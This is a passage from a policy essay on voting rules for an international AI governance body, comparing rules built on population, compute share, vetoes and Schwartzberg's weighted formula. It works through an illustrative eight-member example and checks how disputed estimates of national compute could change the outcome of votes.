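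The list of required signatures is therefore a voting rule. Aarne and Petrie compare two such rules. Under the first, approvers named in advance must all sign, so each has a veto. Under the second, any supermajority of a larger group can approve an update by signing.

Rules are much harder to change if all ten approvers must sign an update than if any seven are enough. Suppose each approver supports a sensible update nine times in ten, independently of the others. About 35 per cent of such updates would pass if all ten had to sign, and almost 99 per cent if seven were enough. The lower requirement also makes abuse easier. If thieves had a one-in-ten chance of stealing any given approver's key, they would obtain all ten about once in ten billion attempts, and at least seven about once in 110,000. These figures assume that each theft is independent, but a flaw in the keys' common design could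 expose all of them together.

Named approvers would suit the United States and China, because neither would have to fear a majority switching off its data centres. But the list of approvers could become outdated, as the Security Council's list of permanent members has. If replacing an approver required an update signed by every approver, a state that had lost its lead in AI could keep its veto for as long as the chips were in use. A supermajority rule avoids this problem but requires the compute hosts to trust the other members.

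That is a lot to ask of a government, because if it lost a vote, its data centres would follow the new rules automatically and it could no longer refuse to comply. In Posner and Sykes's terms, exploitation costs would rise, so founders should want a higher voting threshold than for the same decision in an ordinary treaty. This may be the best argument for named approvers, at least for updates that could disable a country's computing.

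The founders could lower the risk by limiting what an update may do. For example, the chips might accept a tighter cap on the size of training runs if a supermajority approved it, but reject any update that treated one country's data centres differently from another's. This rule would protect a compute host from being singled out without giving it a veto over everything. It would not fully protect the United States or China, because a uniform cap would most restrict the countries where the largest training runs take place.

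## One AI decision counted under each rule

The United States and China host most of the computing power that an international AI body would regulate. If the founders allocated votes by computing power, they would first have to agree on how much each state has. Published estimates differ enough to change the result of a vote.

### Estimates of compute by country

The most recent estimate is *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that traces AI chips through customs records. It estimates that about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American lead is growing. The United States acquired 78 per cent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research.

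Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* earlier put the American share at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. Its sample covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total in March 2025, and Epoch AI no longer maintains it. Epoch AI's newer database of individual sites covers an estimated 46 per cent of that total (90 per cent interval, 30 to 79 per cent), but most of the sites are American.

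Estimates for China are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds because China discloses little about them. Smugglers have also moved many restricted chips into the country. Epoch AI's median estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, about a third of China's total, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records don't resolve this uncertainty because they can contradict each other. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

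Weighting votes by computing power alone would leave most members of a nearly universal body with no votes. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, finds that only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI development and more than 150 have none. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes an academic census of public cloud computing that divides the world into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert" that can do neither.

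### What to measure

An American company's data centre in the Netherlands counts for the Netherlands if votes follow location, and for the United States if they follow ownership. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025. Counting by ownership would move voting weight from states that host foreign companies to the states where those companies have their headquarters. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory to only one. It links Vietnam's companies to one position and its territory to four.

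Neither measure shows who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. Chinese customers can generally rent computing power abroad without breaking American export controls, so counting use would give China more weight than counting location does.

States could manipulate either measure. If location earned votes, a government could subsidize foreign companies to build on its territory. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, estimates that the cost of producing compute varies by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries, so a moderate subsidy could attract a site. But the paper also finds that buyers care about stable regulation and geopolitical alignment, which would limit how many states could attract sites this way. If ownership earned votes, a company could register a subsidiary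 in whichever country its government wanted to strengthen.

A second choice is whether to count all AI chips or only those at the largest sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) lists more than 60 very large data centres operating or under construction in July 2026, with about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. Only three were in China. Counting only these sites would probably reduce China's weight, since one of its largest has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, according to estimates from satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). A minimum size also gives governments a reason to report neighbouring sites as one. Counting every chip avoids this, but it includes much computing that the leading AI companies do not use, as Epoch AI points out.

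A country's share also depends on the unit used. Researchers often convert chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their top speeds at a common kind of arithmetic. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share at about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents but 11.5 per cent in electrical power, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. By number of chips, China has about 18 per cent.

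| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Sites in the 2025 sample | about 75% | 15% |
| Chips by owner, in H100-equivalents | at least 71% | about 5% |
| Chips by owner, in electrical power | no figure | 11.5% |
| Number of AI chips | no figure | about 18% |

Counting planned data centres would move weight towards states with large plans. Companies and governments have announced 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 5 in India and 2.5 in Brazil, compared with roughly 30 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide at the start of 2026. Plans are easy to announce, and some of these sites may never open. A ranking by Voronoi (2025), a data graphics website, is misleading because it evidently mixes plans with installed chips. It lists the Emirates as having the equivalent of 23 million H100s from only 188,000 chips, which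 would make each chip as fast as about 120 H100s.

Any of these measures would need frequent updates. World compute capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a state that added none would lose more than 60 per cent of its share.

Inspectors could check some claims, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes how smugglers have repeatedly evaded American controls. A state with smuggled chips would have to admit to having them to claim votes for them. The founders could discourage exaggeration by charging each host a fee based on the compute it declares. But hosts would then be tempted to hide chips to avoid the fee and inspection, so the founders would still need independent checks.

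### Eight members and three proposals

Suppose an AI body has eight members. The table takes populations from Worldometer's estimates for 2026, rounded to the nearest million except for Tuvalu. The compute figures for the United States and China are Epoch AI's customs-based estimates. The figures for the other six are assumptions for illustration, since no comparable estimates exist. These assumptions are consistent with the known shares of world compute, which are about 5 per cent for all of Europe and almost none for Africa.

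| Member | Population (millions) | Share of population | Share of square roots | Compute (% of world) | Share of the eight's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 349 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 72 | 83.7% |
| China | 1,413 | 37.9% | 28.3% | 10 | 11.6% |
| India | 1,477 | 39.7% | 29.0% | 1 | 1.2% |
| Nigeria | 242 | 6.5% | 11.7% | 0 | 0% |
| Brazil | 214 | 5.7% | 11.0% | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Netherlands | 18 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 0.5 | 0.6% |
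| United Arab Emirates | 12 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 2 | 2.3% |
| Tuvalu | 0.009 | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 3,725 | 100% | 100% | 86 | 100% |

The members vote on three proposals. The first would require developers to report large training runs, and only the United States opposes it. The second would put a levy on compute hosts, and only the United States and China oppose it. The third would create a licensing scheme for frontier models, and only the United States, China, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates support it.

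With equal votes, two thirds of eight is 5.33, so a proposal needs six members. Reporting has seven, the levy six and licensing four.

In a count by population, the levy's supporters have 1,477 + 242 + 214 + 18 + 12 = 1,963 million people, or 52.7 per cent of the total. Licensing's supporters have 349 + 1,413 + 18 + 12 = 1,792 million, or 48.1 per cent. A double majority with the EU's thresholds requires five of the eight members and 65 per cent of their combined population. The levy has enough members but falls well short on population.

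For square root weights, the threshold formula that depends only on the number of members gives 1/2 + 1/√(8π), or about 70 per cent. The square roots of the eight populations, in millions, add up to 132.7. Without the American 18.7 and the Chinese 37.6, the levy's supporters have 76.4, or 57.6 per cent of the total, which is below the threshold. The longer formula, based on the actual populations, gives a threshold of 73 per cent and the same three results.

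The last two rules in the table favour compute hosts. One requires support from members that together host more than half of the membership's compute. The other requires support from five members and lets the United States and China each veto any decision.

| Rule | Needed to pass | Reporting | Levy | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 6 members | 7: passes | 6: passes | 4: fails |
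| Population | 65% | 90.6%: passes | 52.7%: fails | 48.1%: fails |
| Double majority | 5 members and 65% | 7 and 90.6%: passes | 6 and 52.7%: fails | 4 and 48.1%: fails |
| Square root weights | 70% | 85.9%: passes | 57.6%: fails | 48.2%: fails |
| Compute | More than 50% | 16.3%: fails | 4.7%: fails | 98.3%: passes |
| Majority with two vetoes | 5 members, no veto | 7, but vetoed: fails | 6, but vetoed: fails | 4: fails |

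Under the compute rule, the United States can pass or stop any proposal alone, so the other seven members' votes do not matter. Under the population rule, India and China could together pass any proposal without the other six members, because they have 77.6 per cent of the people.

Tuvalu has a decisive vote more often than its size would suggest. If it opposed the levy, the levy would have only five supporters and would fail under equal votes. The licensing scheme needs one more supporter to pass under the rule with two vetoes, and Tuvalu's support would be enough, just as India's would. The scheme's rich supporters would have good reason to offer Tuvalu aid, as Japan did with small members of the whaling commission. The smallest members therefore still matter when the most powerful ones have a veto, provided the rule also requires a majority of members.

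The double majority in the table leaves out the EU's rule that at least four states must oppose a measure to block it. If the eight members copied that rule, the levy would pass, because only the United States and China oppose it. But four states are half of this body and only about a seventh of the EU. A proportional rule would require two opponents to block a measure, and the levy would fail.

### Schwartzberg's average

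Most of these rules count only one thing. In *Revitalizing the United Nations*, the American scholar Joseph Schwartzberg proposed averaging three. Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, gives each state in the General Assembly a voting weight of

*WV* = (*P* + *C* + *M*) / 3

*P* is the state's percentage of the members' total population, *C* is its percentage of contributions to the UN budget, and *M* is its percentage of the membership, which is the same for every state. The three terms stand for democracy, economic strength and sovereign equality. At the time, the formula would have given the United States about 9.1 per cent of the votes, China 7.7 per cent and the smallest states 0.17 per cent each.

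Of the UN's 191 members in 2004, 158 would have lost voting weight under Schwartzberg's proposal. He argued that they should accept this because the General Assembly would gain power to make binding decisions on some subjects. These states would still have had 38 per cent of the votes, which he considered better than 83 per cent in a body whose resolutions bind nobody. The argument is weaker for an AI body that does not exist yet, because small states have no votes in it to give up. They could demand both a large share of the votes and a body with binding powers.

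An AI body could replace contributions with compute. This would reward states for acquiring chips rather than for paying their dues, as Schwartzberg wanted. It would also concentrate votes far more. In the eight-member body, the American weight would be (9.4 + 83.7 + 12.5) / 3 = 35.2 per cent. China would have 20.7 per cent, India 17.8, Nigeria and Brazil 6.3 each, the Emirates 5.0, the Netherlands 4.5 and Tuvalu 4.2.

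With a threshold of two thirds, all three proposals fail. Reporting gets 64.8 per cent, the levy 44.1 and licensing 65.5. The United States has slightly more than a third of the votes, so it can block any proposal alone, although the rules give it no formal veto. Tuvalu's support would again be enough to carry the licensing scheme.

### When the estimate decides the vote

The reporting proposal fails by less than two percentage points under this version of the formula, so the result depends on how the members measure compute. The United States can block the proposal alone only if its three percentages add up to more than 100. Population and membership contribute 9.4 and 12.5, so its share of the eight members' compute must exceed 78.1 per cent.

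| Basis for counting compute | American share of the eight's compute | Votes for reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute acquired since 2022 | 83.7% | 64.8% | Fails |
| The 2025 sample | 79.8% | 66.1% | Fails |
| Europe 2031's forecast for 2031 | 78.9% | 66.4% | Fails |
| Number of chips | 74.4% | 67.9% | Passes |
| Voronoi's totals | at most 63.3% | at least 71.6% | Passes |

The second row and the row for the number of chips both keep the assumed 4 per cent of world compute for India, Brazil, the Netherlands and the Emirates. The chip row also assumes that China's larger share reduces only the American share. The row for 2031 uses shares of 69 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, and adds the capacity announced in the Emirates, India and Brazil, plus half a gigawatt for the Netherlands. Voronoi's totals give only an upper limit, because the calculation leaves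 out every member except the United States and the Emirates.

Starting from Epoch AI's estimate, reporting would pass if about five percentage points of world compute shifted from the United States to China. Estimates of China's share already range from 5 to 18 per cent. The United States would want to count computing speed, and the supporters of reporting would want to count chips or plans. A dispute over statistics would replace the dispute over reporting, and the body's statisticians would come under heavy political pressure. The assumed figures for the four smaller hosts matter less, because those hosts would together need more than 10 per cent of world compute to change the result, over half of all compute outside the United States and China.

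The size of the membership matters more than any of this. If all 193 UN members joined, the United States would have about 25.6 per cent of the votes under the adapted formula, (4.2 + 72 + 0.5) / 3, and China 9.2 per cent. The United States could no longer block reporting by itself, but the two countries together would have 34.7 per cent, barely enough to block the levy. They would have only 21 per cent by population, so if every other member supported the levy, it would pass under the population rule and the double majority. It would also pass with square root weights. Only the compute rule and the explicit veto would protect the United States in both bodies, which is a reason to expect it to prefer them.

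### Different rules for different tasks

An AI body could use different voting rules for different decisions. Advisory *safety standards* could pass with equal votes and a two-thirds threshold, since a state that disagrees can decline to follow them. The vote would still put some pressure on a host to defend its refusal. But if the United States rejected a standard on training runs, the standard would leave out nearly three quarters of the world's compute, so members would have good reason to seek American agreement before voting. If standards became binding, a double majority would be easier to justify, because it prevents a group of small states from imposing rules on most of the world's people.

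*Inspections* work best without a vote on each visit. The founding treaty could set a schedule and let the inspectorate follow it unless two thirds of the members voted to cancel a visit. In the eight-member body, the United States, China, the Netherlands and the Emirates would together have only four of the six votes needed to cancel. The Seabed Authority uses a similar default for mining applications. Hosts would want the treaty to limit what inspectors could see, since access to a data centre could expose trade or military secrets. A small board with equal votes, like the IAEA's, would suit decisions about whether a host had broken the rules.

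An *emergency halt* has to take effect quickly. A mistaken halt of a month would waste expensive computing time and might delay useful research, while a missed one could allow irreversible harm. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning favours a low threshold when delay is harmful, and a short time limit would limit the losses of an outvoted host. For example, five of the eight members could stop all training runs above a certain size for 30 days, and a double majority could renew the halt. The halt would continue if only the United States opposed renewal, but it would end if only China did, because the other seven members have just 62.1 per cent of the population.

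China and India would therefore each have a veto over renewal, while the United States would need one of them or three other members to help block it. Requiring at least two opponents to block renewal would remove both vetoes but still let the United States and China block it together. Both governments might accept that rule, though neither has shown any sign of wanting it. In a body of 193 members, their combined share of the population would be too small to block renewal.

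*Sharing benefits*, such as cheap access to models or money for training, requires deciding how much to give and how to divide it. The states that provide the benefits would reasonably want a say over the amount. The division concerns the people who receive the benefits, so population is a better basis for that vote than compute. It would be useful to require a separate majority of members as well, because India and China could otherwise divide everything between themselves.

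The Global Environment Facility's rule suits the *budget* well. To pass, a budget would need the support of 60 per cent of members, and those members would have to provide at least 60 per cent of contributions. But if the body charged members in proportion to compute, the United States would pay 83.7 per cent and could block every budget. Capping each member's share at 40 per cent would remove this veto, since blocking a budget takes more than 40 per cent of contributions. The other members would have to pay the difference, and some could not afford much.

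### Hosts that leave and hosts that take control

The voting rules that best restrain compute hosts are also the most likely to drive them away. In the eight-member example, the levy passes under equal votes with six supporters, the minimum required. If the United States and China then left, the remaining members would have 4.7 per cent of the original compute, and the levy would raise very little. Companies might also move some data centres to the countries that had left. Lokshin finds small cost differences between locations, which suggests that a levy of more than about a fifth could outweigh the advantage of many locations.

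A simple calculation compares this risk with the risk of a veto. Suppose the United States would stay in a body without vetoes with probability *p*. A decision would then cover all the world's compute if it stayed and 28 per cent if it left, assuming that every other country joined. With a veto, the United States would always stay, but only a fraction *v* of the necessary decisions would pass. The body without vetoes covers more compute on average if

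0.28 + 0.72*p* > *v*

If the United States is equally likely to stay or leave, the left side is 64 per cent, so a body with a veto would have to pass more than that share of the necessary decisions to do better.

This calculation overstates the case for the body without vetoes when partial coverage is nearly worthless. If the purpose is to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, limits on 28 per cent of the world's compute may achieve little, and the comparison is then between *p* and *v*. Both depend on the task. A host might tolerate losing a vote on reporting but leave over a halt, while a body with a veto might agree on common tests for models but never on a levy. The United States has already refused to support even non-binding AI bodies at the UN, which suggests that *p* is currently low for almost any binding power and that a veto alone would not persuade it to join.

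A host with a majority of the votes is more dangerous to the others than a host with a veto. With a veto, the United States can stop the levy, but it needs the support of four other members to impose the licensing scheme. If votes were weighted by compute, it could impose the scheme alone. It could then set conditions that its own companies already met but new developers in India or Brazil could not meet, and describe the scheme as an international safety rule. If the United States had stayed out, India and Brazil would at least have been free to write their own rules.

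The other members have some leverage over a host that threatens to leave. The Netherlands would have almost no voting weight if votes were based on compute, yet the makers of the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and data centres are only part of it. If the states that supply chips and equipment made their exports depend on membership, leaving would harm the United States and China more, and the others would not have to concede as many votes to keep them. Suppliers would lose sales, and the United States could retaliate, so the threat would be credible only if several suppliers acted together.
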